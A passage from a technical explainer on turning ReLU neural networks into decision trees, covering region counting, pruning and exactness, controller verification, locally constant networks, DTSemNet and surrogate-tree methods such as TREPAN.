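A computer can count patterns with little memory by testing each of the 2ᴺ candidates with linear programs and storing only the running total. This may take a very long time, since 96 neurons have about 8 × 10²⁸ candidates. Hanin and Rolnick avoid most of this work by adding neurons one at a time and splitting only the regions that each new boundary crosses, so the work depends mainly on how many regions exist. *Bounding and Counting* instead uses a mixed-integer solver, with one on-off variable per neuron,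 to list every feasible combination within a limited domain.

If exact counting takes too long, sampling can estimate the count. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, add random constraints that each eliminate about half of the remaining activation patterns. They estimate the number of patterns from how many constraints it takes to eliminate them all. This gives a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability. The method is considerably faster than exact counting, and its bounds are of similar orders of magnitude to the exact counts.

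### Why the tree is larger than the network

A network is compact because it uses the same weights in many regions, whereas a tree stores the result for each region separately. In the worked network, z3 has two weights and a bias, but each of its four tests in the full tree has its own coefficients. The network has 11 weights and biases in total, while the tree's seven tests and eight leaves contain 45 numbers.

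This happens even with one hidden layer. A network with two inputs and 64 neurons has 257 weights and biases, but its 2,081 formulas contain 6,243 numbers. Each neuron contributes the same weights to every formula on its "on" side.

Depth makes the difference larger. Montúfar and colleagues explain that when a layer maps several parts of the input space to the same output, everything the later layers compute is repeated in each part. The sawtooth network has 61 weights and biases, while the smallest exact tree has 3,071 numbers, made up of 1,023 thresholds and two numbers in each of its 1,024 leaves. The tree is still quick to use if it is balanced, because each input then needs only ten comparisons.

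Letting branches share nodes, as Schlüter and colleagues do, doesn't reduce the number of formulas in the sawtooth. Each layer applies the same operation to its input, but each piece of the sawtooth has a different formula in terms of the original x.

The network's 61 parameters determine all 3,071 numbers in the tree. Someone who knows that every layer folds the interval in half can work out the whole sawtooth, but someone given only the tree would have to infer the folding from the pattern of thresholds and slopes.

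## Pruning the tree and what pruning does to exactness

If a network has many neurons and few input variables, most leaves of its full tree are unreachable. Feasibility pruning removes only paths whose tests contradict one another, so the smaller tree still equals the network on every input. Data-guided pruning keeps only the paths that records in some data set follow. It can shrink the tree much further, but the tree then has no output for an input whose path was removed.

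### Removing paths that no input can follow

A test is unnecessary if the earlier tests on its path already determine its answer. Schlüter and colleagues call such a test vacuous, and prove that bypassing every vacuous test leaves the function unchanged. In their structures several paths can share a node, and a shared test can be removed only if all the paths leading to it force the same answer. Merging branches can therefore prevent some pruning.

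A computer can check whether a test can be pruned by solving two linear programs. These find the largest and smallest values of the neuron's pre-activation, a linear expression, subject to the linear inequalities from earlier tests on the path. If the largest value is not above zero, the neuron is always off at that point in the tree. If the smallest value is above zero, the neuron is always on. Otherwise inputs can take both branches, and the test stays.

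In the worked network, if z1 is on and z2 is off, the pre-activation of z3 is x1 − x2 − 0.5. This ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 over the inputs that reach the test, so pruning keeps both branches. If z1 and z2 are both off, the pre-activation of z3 is always −0.5, so pruning can remove the test and its "on" leaf. This reduces the tree from eight leaves to seven without changing any input's score.

Limiting the domain can remove more branches. If x1 never exceeds 0.5, for example, only three leaves remain, all with a score of 1. The smaller tree is exact only within that domain. Solvers also work to a small tolerance, so they can misclassify a branch whose region is extremely thin.

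### Building only the branches that inputs can reach

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, run these checks while they build the tree, so they never create an infeasible branch. They convert controllers that choose the action with the highest output. At each node, their algorithm considers the inputs that can reach it and applies one of three rules:

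1. If some hidden neuron can still be either on or off, split on the earliest such neuron.
2. If every hidden neuron's state is settled but at least two actions can still have the highest output, split on the difference between their outputs.
3. If only one action can have the highest output, create a leaf with that action.

Chang and colleagues call the result a "soft" decision tree because each test applies a logistic function to its weighted sum and compares the output with 0.5. Each test is still oblique and each input follows a single path, so the tree works like the others described here.

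For the worked network's two classes, the rules produce the 10-leaf classifier without first building the 16-leaf one. Seven of the 10 leaves are still labeled "high" because the first rule splits on a neuron even when the split doesn't affect the class. The same happens in Chang and colleagues' own example, a network with one hidden neuron. Its tree has three leaves, but testing only whether one feature exceeds 0.001 gives the same actions.

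### The size bound

Chang and colleagues bound the tree's size by applying the one-layer formula for regions to each layer and multiplying the results. With m actions, the output comparisons then split each region into at most 2^(m−1) leaves. For d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons, the number of nodes therefore grows no faster than

(nᵈ/d!)ᴸ · 2ᵐ

Chang and colleagues describe this bound as polynomial in the width of the layers, which is true only if the numbers of inputs, layers and actions are fixed, because all three appear in exponents. Doubling the width of two hidden layers multiplies the bound by 16 if there are two inputs, by 256 if there are four and by about a million if there are ten.

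The table lists the more precise version of the bound, calculated with the full one-layer formula. Chang and colleagues used networks of the first two sizes. The third size is the second with its layers widened to 32 neurons each.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Actions | Leaves without pruning | Most leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 and 32 | 3 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 million |
| 4 | 8 and 8 | 2 | 131,072 | 53,138 |
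| 4 | 32 and 32 | 2 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 billion |

If the network has at least as many inputs as each layer has neurons, the bound is no better than the size of the full tree.

### Verifying controllers

Verifying a controller means proving that it behaves as required from every starting state in some range. A tree can replace the network in such a proof only if it matches the network on every state that could arise, and feasibility pruning guarantees that it does. The tree may also make the proof easier, because the solver has to handle only conditions on the state, without the extra variable and either-or condition that each neuron in the network adds.

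Chang and colleagues tested this on two standard control tasks. In MountainCar, which has two state variables and three actions, they asked whether the car reaches the hilltop within T steps from any starting position in a narrow range. In CartPole, which has four state variables and two actions, a cart has to balance a pole, and they asked whether the pole is within 12 degrees of upright after T steps. Converting each network took less than 60 seconds.

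One verification method puts all T steps into a single formula, with a copy of the controller for each step. The researchers tried it on a MountainCar network with only one hidden neuron, whose tree has three leaves. Verifying the network took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) beyond 38 steps, and verifying the tree took that long beyond 64. On CartPole, verification exceeded that time for every controller beyond 10 steps.

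The other method advances one or two steps at a time. It then draws a rectangle around all the states the system could have reached and continues from there. This takes less computation, but the rectangles also include states that the system can't reach, so the method may fail to verify a safe controller. Over 200 steps of MountainCar, this method verified the tree up to 21 times faster than the network. Over 25 steps of CartPole, it verified the tree up to twice as fast. The networks included one with two layers of 32 neurons for MountainCar and ones with one or two layers of 8 for CartPole. The tree's advantage grew with the number of layers.

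Chang and colleagues found that the trees for CartPole grew faster than those for MountainCar, and attributed this to the additional inputs. That probably also explains the smaller speed-up. They used their own solver throughout and left a fuller comparison with the best verification tools to future work. The tree's advantage might be smaller against a tool designed for networks. The trees also took longer to choose an action as the number of layers grew, so Chang and colleagues suggest running the network and using the tree only for verification.

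### Building the full tree first

EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree), which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, removes infeasible paths only after building the full tree. It turns each leaf into a rule that lists the inequalities on its path, then deletes every rule whose inequalities contradict one another. This pruning is exact, but the method must create 2ᴺ leaves before it can delete any.

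Nguyen and colleagues timed the conversion of networks trained on HIGGS, a large particle physics data set. Conversion took 1.94 seconds with 10 hidden neurons, 34 minutes with 20 and about 24 days with 30. Every ten added neurons multiplied the time by about 1,000, as expected if each neuron doubles the work. For a single input, EC-DT can skip the tree and build only the rule for that input's activation pattern, which took 0.0035 seconds on average.

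In the main tests, the networks had two hidden layers of five neurons, which allow 1,024 on/off patterns. The final trees averaged between 10 and 282 rules, depending on the data set, and agreed with the networks on every test input. Removing infeasible paths can't account for all of this reduction. The wine data have 13 features, normally enough for the five first-layer neurons to produce all 32 of their on/off patterns. A tree that loses only its infeasible paths should therefore keep at least 32 rules, but the wine trees averaged 27.

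This is probably because Nguyen and colleagues also applied pessimistic pruning, a procedure from the tree-learning program C5 that uses data to decide which branches to keep. The perfect agreement between the pruned trees and their networks on test inputs therefore doesn't prove that they agree on every input.

### Keeping only the paths that data follow

RENTT, the algorithm by Monke and colleagues, uses data to decide which branches to build:

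1. Run every record through the first layer and collect the distinct activation patterns.
2. For each pattern that occurs, compute the next layer's effective matrix and add the matching nodes to the tree.
3. Repeat for each later layer, extending the patterns already found.
4. Store the formula for the score at each leaf, along with the records that reach it.

The tree includes only branches that at least one record follows, so it has at most one leaf per record. The stored records also show which regions contain too little data to check the network's behaviour there.

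For networks with 12 hidden neurons, RENTT's trees had between 39 and 398 nodes, while a full tree with 12 levels of tests has 8,191. The smallest tree came from a network trained on |x|, a function that needs only one test and two leaves, so pruning alone can leave a tree much larger than necessary. A network with 96 hidden neurons, trained to predict forest cover type from 54 features, produced a tree with 7.6 million nodes, or about 13 for each of the 581,012 records in the data set.

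Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on three small classification data sets, using ten networks of each size. They fitted power laws to the results for the larger networks and extended the curves to 10,000 hidden neurons, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations.

| | EC-DT | RENTT |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of run time with N neurons | N^18.9 to N^19.0 | N^1.3 to N^1.5 |
| Growth of memory | N^8.6 to N^8.7 | N^1.7 to N^1.9 |
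| Run time at 10,000 neurons | more than 10⁵⁷ seconds | 3 to 30 minutes |
| Memory at 10,000 neurons | more than 10²³ GB | 31 to 630 GB |

Much of the difference arises because the two methods build different trees. The data sets contain 150, 768 and 1,728 records, so RENTT needs at most 1,728 leaves, while EC-DT creates a leaf for every conceivable pattern. The comparison shows how much computation data-guided pruning saves, but it does not show that RENTT can take only minutes to build a tree that is exact everywhere.

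The power law also understates EC-DT's growth. A run time that doubles with every neuron grows like N¹⁹ near 27 neurons, but increasingly steeply after that. At 10,000 neurons, the number of seconds would have about 3,000 digits, compared with 58 under the power law. RENTT's curve is more plausible because the number of records limits the number of leaves. Even so, the upper memory estimate is more than six times the 96 GB in the researchers' workstation, and larger data sets would need more memory.

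Monke and colleagues explain that they kept the patterns that occurred in either the training or the test data, so their trees were guaranteed to match the networks on the test data. That match does not measure how often a new input would lack a path.

### How large the gaps can be

Suppose a data set has records in six of the worked network's regions but none in the region where z1 is off and z2 and z3 are on. This region covers 6.25 per cent of the unit square, and the data-guided tree has no path for it. For example, the input (0.8, 0.9) passes the test x1 + x2 − 1.5 > 0, but the tree has no branch for that result.

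The software should report the gap at this point rather than delete the test, even though every record that reached the test had the same result. Without the test, the input would end at the leaf with a score of 1, although the network's score is 0.6. The tree would give the wrong score throughout the missing region and the wrong class in a quarter of it.

The share of held-out records without a path through the tree estimates the share of future inputs without one, provided that future inputs come from the same distribution. The share of training records that are alone in their region gives a similar estimate, because the tree would have had no path for such a record if that record had been missing from the data.

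In Sudjianto and colleagues' credit network, at least 6,900 of the roughly 7,900 records were alone in their regions, so by this measure a data-guided tree would lack a path for almost nine in ten new applicants. A tree for Lee and colleagues' more accurate digit networks would likewise lack a path for nearly every new image.

### Finding and filling the gaps

A program can detect a gap at runtime by comparing each new input's activation pattern with a stored list. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes such a monitor, built for a different purpose. The monitor stores the patterns from the training data and warns that the network's decision has no support in that data if every stored pattern differs from the new one in too many neurons. With a suitable limit on the number of differing neurons, the warnings caught a significant portion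 of the network's misclassifications with few false alarms.

To detect gaps in a tree, the monitor has to check for an exact match with a stored pattern. In the worked network, the missing pattern differs from a stored one only in the state of z3, so a monitor that allowed one difference would give no warning, even though the two patterns have different formulas.

Linear programs can find gaps before any input falls into them. The data-guided tree for the worked network lacks two branches, both with z1 off and z3 on. The branch with z2 off is infeasible, so leaving it out is harmless. For the branch with z2 on, maximising x1 + x2 − 1.5 gives 0.5 at the input (1, 1), so the gap is real and (1, 1) falls in it. Repeating this for every missing branch, including those on newly added paths, makes the tree exact everywhere, but takes about as much work as building it with feasibility checks from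 the start.

For a classifier, it may be enough to find the regions that the boundary between classes crosses. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes an algorithm that could do this, though it was designed for networks that separate a system's safe states from its unsafe ones. The algorithm starts from one region on the boundary, uses a linear program to check which of the region's sides the boundary crosses, moves to the regions beyond those sides and repeats. It finds every region on a connected boundary, but a boundary in several pieces would need a starting region on each. Stargalla and colleagues list other algorithms that move between neighbouring regions to find all the regions of a network.

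In the worked network, the boundary between high and low crosses the region where all three neurons are on and leaves it at (0.875, 0.125) and (0.875, 0.875). Following the boundary past the second point switches z1 off and leads directly into the missing region. The search visits three regions and skips the four where the score is always 1.

Once somebody finds an input in a gap, adding its path is simple. The program follows the tree to the missing branch, uses the recursion to compute the remaining tests, and stores the new formula at the leaf. For (0.8, 0.9), this adds the leaf 4 − 2x1 − 2x2, which gives the correct score of 0.6 and covers the whole missing region. Monke and colleagues point out that this requires the original network's weights, so a data-guided tree that must handle new inputs can't fully replace the network.

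## Training networks that convert exactly into decision trees

The conversions described so far start from a trained network and do not control the shape of the resulting tree. Lee and Jaakkola instead train a "locally constant network", whose output is constant within each region. It converts exactly into an oblique tree with constant leaves, and the number of neurons, chosen before training, sets the tree's depth.

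### From linear to constant regions

A ReLU network's score usually varies within a region, but its activation pattern and gradient don't, so any function of the pattern or gradient is constant within each region. The simplest architecture that uses this, called the canonical architecture, doesn't use the score and looks up its output in a table with one entry per activation pattern.

Replacing the worked network's score with a table of constants, one per region, makes the network locally constant. The constant with the lowest squared error in each region is the region's average score, which is 1 in the four flat regions, 2/3 in the two small triangles where z3 and only one other neuron are on, and 4/9 where all three are on. The new model has constant leaves but only approximates the old score, which is why Lee and Jaakkola train such networks from scratch.

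### Equivalence and size

Lee and Jaakkola prove that locally constant networks and oblique trees with constant leaves can express exactly the same functions.

A tree of depth T can be turned into a network with one hidden layer that has a neuron for each of the tree's tests, of which there are up to 2ᵀ − 1. The activation pattern records the result of every test, including tests that the input would never reach in the tree. A table stores each leaf's value under every pattern that matches the tests on the leaf's path, regardless of the other neurons' states.

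Converting a network into a tree starts with arranging its neurons in a chain, one per layer. Each neuron receives the original input and the outputs of all earlier neurons. Any network fits this form, because a layer of several neurons can be split into one-neuron layers with zero weights between them. The tree then tests the neurons in order, as in the conversion of an ordinary network, but each leaf holds the table's output for its pattern instead of a formula. M neurons give M levels, 2ᴹ − 1 tests and 2ᴹ leaves.

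Twelve neurons can therefore represent a tree with 4,096 leaves, but an arbitrary tree of the same depth may need 4,095 neurons. The small network can produce only trees whose tests are closely related. Lee and Jaakkola show that the coefficients of any two tests on the same level differ only by multiples of the coefficients of earlier tests. In the worked network, the four tests for z3 have coefficients (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), all of which are sums of the coefficients of z1 and z2.

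For example, suppose a tree first tests x1 > 0.5, then tests x2 > 0.5 on one branch and x3 > 0.5 on the other, and has four different leaf values. This tree needs three neurons, one for each test. With two, the second neuron's coefficients could differ between the branches only by a multiple of (1, 0, 0), so its test couldn't switch from x2 to x3.

The shared weights save memory. With 2,048 features and 12 levels, the explicit tree's tests contain about 8.4 million numbers, while the 12 neurons have about 25,000 weights and biases.

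*Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (2023) uses the same proof for networks that recommend one of K treatments. Its trees have one level for each neuron, plus K(K − 1)/2 levels to compare every pair of treatments. The running comparison in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* would need only K − 1 levels to compare the treatments.

### Training

Gradient descent can't train the canonical architecture because the gradient with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. A small change in the weights moves the region boundaries slightly, but the output for a training example changes only if a boundary crosses that example.

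Lee and Jaakkola solve this with a "standard" architecture. It replaces the activation pattern with the gradients of all the neurons' outputs with respect to the input, and the table with a second network or a single linear layer for classification. The gradients depend on the weights, so training can adjust them.

These gradients carry the same information as the activation pattern. A neuron's output has a gradient of zero when the neuron is off. When it is on, the gradient is non-zero unless the earlier neurons already determine its state. The gradient of the final score alone does not distinguish all the regions. In the worked network, it is (0, 0) in four of the seven regions, but the gradients of the three neurons together are different in each region.

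Standard back-propagation finds the gradient of one output at a time, so repeating it for M neurons takes on the order of M³ operations. Lee and Jaakkola compute all the gradients during the forward pass, using the recursion for the exact formula to build each neuron's gradient from those of earlier neurons. This takes on the order of M² operations.

One obstacle remains. If a neuron is off for an example, its gradient is zero whatever its weights are, so the example gives no information about how to change them. Lee and Jaakkola therefore begin with softplus and gradually replace it with ReLU:

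a = λ · ReLU(z) + (1 − λ) · softplus(z)

Here λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At z = −0.5, the slope of this function is 0.38 at the start, 0.19 halfway through and 0 at the end. Neurons that would be off under ReLU can therefore still learn early on, and the finished network is exactly locally constant.

Lee and Jaakkola also use DropConnect, which sets randomly chosen weights to zero at each training step. Each weight appears in many of the tree's tests, so zeroing one changes many tests. It can also switch a neuron on for examples where it was off, so that the neuron's weights can be trained on those examples. On a set of molecules screened for activity against HIV, training failed without the gradual change to ReLU. DropConnect improved the results further, on both the training molecules and new ones.

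A network with M neurons has at most 2ᴹ different outputs, which is coarse for regression. Lee and Jaakkola therefore also build ensembles by training one network, freezing it, and training the next to improve the sum of their predictions. These networks keep softplus throughout, so their outputs are only approximately constant within each region and the ensembles don't convert exactly into trees.

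### Results on molecules

Lee and Jaakkola tested the method on five data sets from MoleculeNet, a collection for predicting the properties of molecules. Bace labels molecules by whether they block an enzyme, and HIV by whether they block the virus. SIDER covers 27 kinds of side effect, and Tox21 covers 12 kinds of toxicity. For these four, the inputs are 2,048 yes-or-no features that record which chemical substructures a molecule contains. In PDBbind, the task is to predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein.

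CART, the standard algorithm for axis-aligned trees, chooses one test at a time. HHCART does the same for oblique trees, while TAO repeatedly refits the tests of an existing tree. The ordinary ReLU network in the table has the same form as the locally constant one but outputs the linear score. The first four columns give the AUC, where higher is better, and the last gives the error.

| Model | Bace | HIV | SIDER | Tox21 | PDBbind |
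|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.652 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.651 | 1.573 |
| HHCART | 0.545 | 0.636 | 0.570 | 0.638 | 1.530 |
| TAO | 0.734 | 0.627 | 0.577 | 0.676 | – |
| Locally constant network | 0.839 | 0.728 | 0.624 | 0.781 | 1.508 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.813 | 1.627 |
| Random forest | 0.869 | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.839 | 1.256 |
| Ensemble of softplus networks | 0.874 | 0.757 | 0.685 | 0.822 | 1.219 |

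The locally constant network beat the other single trees on all five data sets. On PDBbind its error was only 1.4 per cent lower than HHCART's, although Lee and Jaakkola describe the margin as large on every data set. The random forest of 500 trees did better than the network on all five.

The ordinary ReLU network converts into a tree with linear leaves, which makes it the most useful comparison for someone choosing between the two kinds of conversion. It did better than the network with constant leaves on HIV, SIDER and Tox21 but worse on Bace and PDBbind, so constant leaves don't consistently help or hurt.

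Karthikeyan, Jain and colleagues (2021) independently tested locally constant networks in *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent*, and obtained a similar AUC on HIV (0.738) and a lower one on Bace (0.791). On Letter, where the task is to recognise the 26 letters from 16 features, the networks classified 66.3 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 70.1 per cent for CART. Karthikeyan and colleagues suspect that the networks did worse because they can represent only a restricted set of trees. This would also explain why the results on Letter differ from those on the molecular datasets. Sharing weights limits overfitting when there are thousands of features, but Letter has few features and many classes, so it probably needs many unrelated tests.

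### Other ways to train oblique trees

Oblique trees are hard to train because each test can split the data in so many ways. With N records and D features, an axis-aligned test has about N × D possible splits, or 10,000 for 1,000 records and 10 features. An oblique test on the same data has around 10²³. Algorithms that choose one test at a time also tend to settle on suboptimal trees, since a test that looks good now may leave poor options further down. Exact solvers consider the whole tree, but Lee and Jaakkola note that they don't scale to trees deeper than about four levels.

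Gradient descent can adjust every test at once, but a hard yes-or-no test has no useful gradient. One solution is a soft tree, which replaces each test with a sigmoid so that an input follows both branches to different degrees. Hardening the tests afterwards can increase the error. On CTSlice, a data set of medical scans, Karthikeyan and colleagues found that a soft tree with gradually sharpened tests had an error of 12.2, compared with 5.8 for CART. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that soft oblique tests make individual trees harder to interpret.

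Mao and Cao (2024), in *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, reduce the accuracy lost in hardening. They train the tree with increasingly steep sigmoids, start each round from the previous solution, and recalculate the leaf values with hard tests. Across 16 data sets, their single trees averaged 0.17 per cent lower test accuracy than a random forest, and 2.03 per cent higher with linear leaves.

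DGT, a method by Karthikeyan and colleagues, makes predictions with hard tests but computes gradients as if each test had a slope near its threshold. This technique, called the straight-through estimator, gives every test a training signal, but the gradients are those of a different function from the one that makes the predictions.

Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024), in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, avoid the trick for classification by encoding the tree as a ReLU network called DTSemNet. *Neural Random Forests* (2016) had already rewritten trees as sparse networks, but used the trees mainly as a starting point for further training. DTSemNet keeps the tree's structure fixed, so the trained network is still a tree.

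For each test t > 0, DTSemNet computes ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), only one of which is positive. Each leaf's score is the sum of these values over all the tests, leaving out any value that is positive only when the input takes a branch away from that leaf. The values left out of the correct leaf's score are all zero, while every other leaf's score leaves out at least one positive value, so the correct leaf always has the highest score.

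A small tree for the worked network's classes first tests whether x1 − 0.875 > 0 and returns "low" if so. Otherwise it tests whether x1 − x2 − 0.75 > 0 and returns "low" if so and "high" if not. At (0.8, 0.02), the tests give −0.075 and 0.03, so the two positive values are 0.075 and 0.03. The leaf for passing the first test scores 0.03, the leaf for failing both scores 0.075, and the leaf for failing only the first scores 0.105. The last score is the highest, so the class is "low", as in the tree.

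The scores change continuously with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent works. The table gives the percentage of test examples classified correctly. Karthikeyan and colleagues measured the results for locally constant networks, and Panda and colleagues report the others.

| Data set | Locally constant | CART | DGT | TAO | DTSemNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 67.5 | 57.5 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
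| Pendigits | 93.3 | 89.9 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | 88.9 | 85.6 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Letter | 66.3 | 70.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 89.2 |

DTSemNet can represent any oblique tree of the chosen shape, but it needs separate weights for every test. The tree for the Letter dataset has ten levels, so it can have up to 1,023 tests. Smaller trees can be enough for control tasks. In a simulated spacecraft landing, a DTSemNet tree with five levels earned an average reward of 252.5, while an ordinary network with the same number of trained weights earned 245.

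Predicting a number is harder, because the output comes from a single leaf and the choice of leaf has no useful gradient. The 2024 version used a straight-through estimator for this step. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) instead blends the predictions of the four highest-scoring leaves, reduces the number blended to one during training, and then refits the leaves' linear formulas. On CTSlice, this lowered the error from 1.45 to 1.09, compared with 1.16 for a version of TAO with linear leaves. The new method also spread the data over more of the tree's 32 leaves.

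The title's "approximation-free" is somewhat overstated for these regression trees. The gradients are exact at each stage, but while the tests are being learned, those gradients are of the blend rather than of the final tree.

### The limit for shallow networks

DTSemNet chooses the same leaf as the tree, but its scores are continuous. This difference matters because of Kumar's result on shallow networks, which separates matching a class from matching a score and depends on how large a network's weights must be.

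Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, measure a function by how large the weights of a network with one hidden layer must be to represent it. Their measure is the smallest value of half the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases, that lets networks of any width approximate the function as closely as desired. This measure is natural because weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps the same sum small.

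*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) showed that, for functions of one input that are flat at both ends, the minimum weight penalty equals the total amount by which the slope changes. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of ε has a slope of 1/ε. The slope changes by this amount at each end, so the penalty is 2/ε. The penalty is 20 for a ramp of width 0.1, 200 for one of width 0.01, and infinite for a vertical step. Adding neurons doesn't reduce it.

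The box function in Kumar's proof also has infinite cost, with any number of inputs. Sloping its sides turns it into a flat-topped pyramid, but this doesn't solve the problem if there are two or more inputs. Ongie and colleagues prove that in this case, a piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded area generally has infinite cost.

Blurring the box with a Gaussian makes the cost finite. But for a box of fixed volume and a blur of width σ, Kumar's upper bound on the cost grows by a factor of about 3.8/σ with each extra input, or 38 if σ is 0.1. The true cost may grow more slowly.

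Kumar also concludes that smoothing each test with a sigmoid leaves the cost infinite for trees with two or more tests. But the proof assumes that all the tests point in perpendicular directions, and such tests can't enclose a bounded box. For a bounded box, the smoothed function and its derivatives decay exponentially outside the box, so the cost is finite by a theorem of Ongie and colleagues.

In practice, a shallow network trained with weight decay to copy a tree's 0-or-1 output blurs the edges, and sharper edges need larger weights. Kumar trained networks on a box with five inputs and found that half the sum of squared weights rose from 24 with 8 neurons to 375 with 256. These weights came from training and are not the smallest possible, so some of the rise may come from having more neurons.

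Depth can reduce the weight norm a network needs to represent a function. Ongie and colleagues describe a function that requires an infinite norm with one hidden layer but a small, finite norm with two. A deep ReLU network is still continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1, but it can produce a steep slope from modest weights, as the ten-layer sawtooth does.

The limit is consistent with the equivalence Lee and Jaakkola prove, because their networks' outputs depend on activation patterns or gradients, which jump at boundaries.

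### When to choose this route

Someone who has to explain a network already in use should convert that network, since a newly trained one may behave differently. Training a convertible network makes sense for a new project if the user can fix the tree's size in advance and constant leaves are precise enough. If the output has to vary smoothly, a small ordinary ReLU network is a better choice, because its exact tree has linear leaves.

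The results so far favour locally constant networks for data with thousands of features and few examples, and DTSemNet for larger data sets with many classes. A small ordinary network is also worth training for comparison, because neither method is sure to beat it.

A locally constant network also gives an answer for every input, unlike a tree that keeps only the paths its data followed. Lee and Jaakkola examined a 12-neuron network on the Bace dataset. Training molecules reached only 86 of its 4,096 leaves, and 7.9 per cent of test molecules landed in leaves that no training molecule had reached. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has no data for setting the values of such leaves, but here the shared weights determine them. The AUC was 0.89 for test molecules in these new leaves and 0.84 for the others. But with 11 neurons, it was 0.77 for molecules in new leaves and 0.84 for the others.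 If the test set was the usual tenth of the data, each comparison involves only about ten molecules in new leaves, so the results show little beyond the values being reasonable.

The exponential number of leaves saves memory but makes the tree hard to read. Reaching any of the 86 leaves that contain data takes 12 tests, each of which can involve 2,048 features. Lee and Jaakkola drew a tree with 16 leaves for the HIV data, showed only the largest weights in each test, and called the drawing a proof of concept. But accuracy on the same data kept improving as they added levels, so a tree small enough to read would have been less accurate.

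Limiting the number of neurons before training therefore helps keep the whole tree small enough to read. Four neurons, for example, give at most 15 tests and 16 leaves. For a deeper network, reading the path for one input or studying the neurons' weights is more practical, since every test in the tree is a combination of those weights.

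## Fitting a small tree to a network and training networks to allow it

If a network's exact tree is too large to read and nobody can replace the network with a smaller one, a surrogate tree can still give an overview. Fitting one usually takes five steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, which can be training data, new unlabelled data or artificial examples.
2. Run the network on each input and record its class, score or probabilities.
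3. Fit a tree to these outputs with a standard algorithm such as CART.
4. Limit the tree's depth or number of leaves, and prune branches that don't improve its agreement with the network.
5. Measure the agreement on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

The network supplies the labels, so there is no shortage of data, and the work of fitting the tree doesn't depend on the number of regions. The main difficulty is choosing inputs from which a small tree can learn the behaviour that matters.

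### Generating extra inputs

A standard tree algorithm chooses its lower tests using very few records, because every test splits the data again. TREPAN, the algorithm by Craven and Shavlik, addresses this shortage by generating new inputs. At each node, it draws a value for every feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node. The network then labels the new inputs. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

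In the worked network, suppose the first test is x1 ≥ 0.875, which leaves only the two small triangles (together 1/64 of the square) misclassified. Only one or two of 100 evenly spread training records would fall in the triangles, compared with about 18 of 1,000 generated inputs with x1 below 0.875.

TREPAN expands the node with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. For the node that covers x1 below 0.875, the product is 7/8 × 1/56 = 1/64, which is the share of the square that the tree still gets wrong. TREPAN makes a node a leaf once it has established, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of the inputs there have the same class. About 98 per cent of this node's inputs are high, so it already meets that standard, and TREPAN would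 leave the triangles misclassified.

A test can also combine n conditions and hold if at least m of them are true, for example two out of three. This is called an "m-of-n" test. The table compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the training data.

| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Tests in TREPAN tree | Tests in C4.5 tree |
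|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN was more accurate than C4.5 on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Its trees also had fewer tests, but some of those tests contain several conditions. Measured by number of conditions, the TREPAN tree was much smaller than the C4.5 tree on protein-coding DNA (36 conditions against 155), about the same size on votes, somewhat larger on heart disease and twice as large on promoters.

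*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) adds a guarantee to this approach. If the sample is large enough and the tree makes few enough errors on it, the tree disagrees with the network on less than a chosen share of inputs, with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds only for inputs from the distribution that generated the sample.

These methods use the network only to label inputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that also uses the network's internal structure. This lets it find a tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known algorithms that learn from data or queries alone. The algorithm assumes that the network's internal features represent the steps of a decision tree, so it helps only if the network already computes something tree-like.

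### Learning from probabilities

A class label hides how close the decision was. For example, a network might give a handwritten 4 that resembles a 9 a probability of 0.8 for 4 and 0.2 for 9, and a tree can learn from both numbers. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, use such probabilities to train soft oblique trees. At each node, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

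p(x) = sigmoid(β(w·x + b))

Training determines the weights w and the bias b. A larger β pushes the branch probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the classes. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path.

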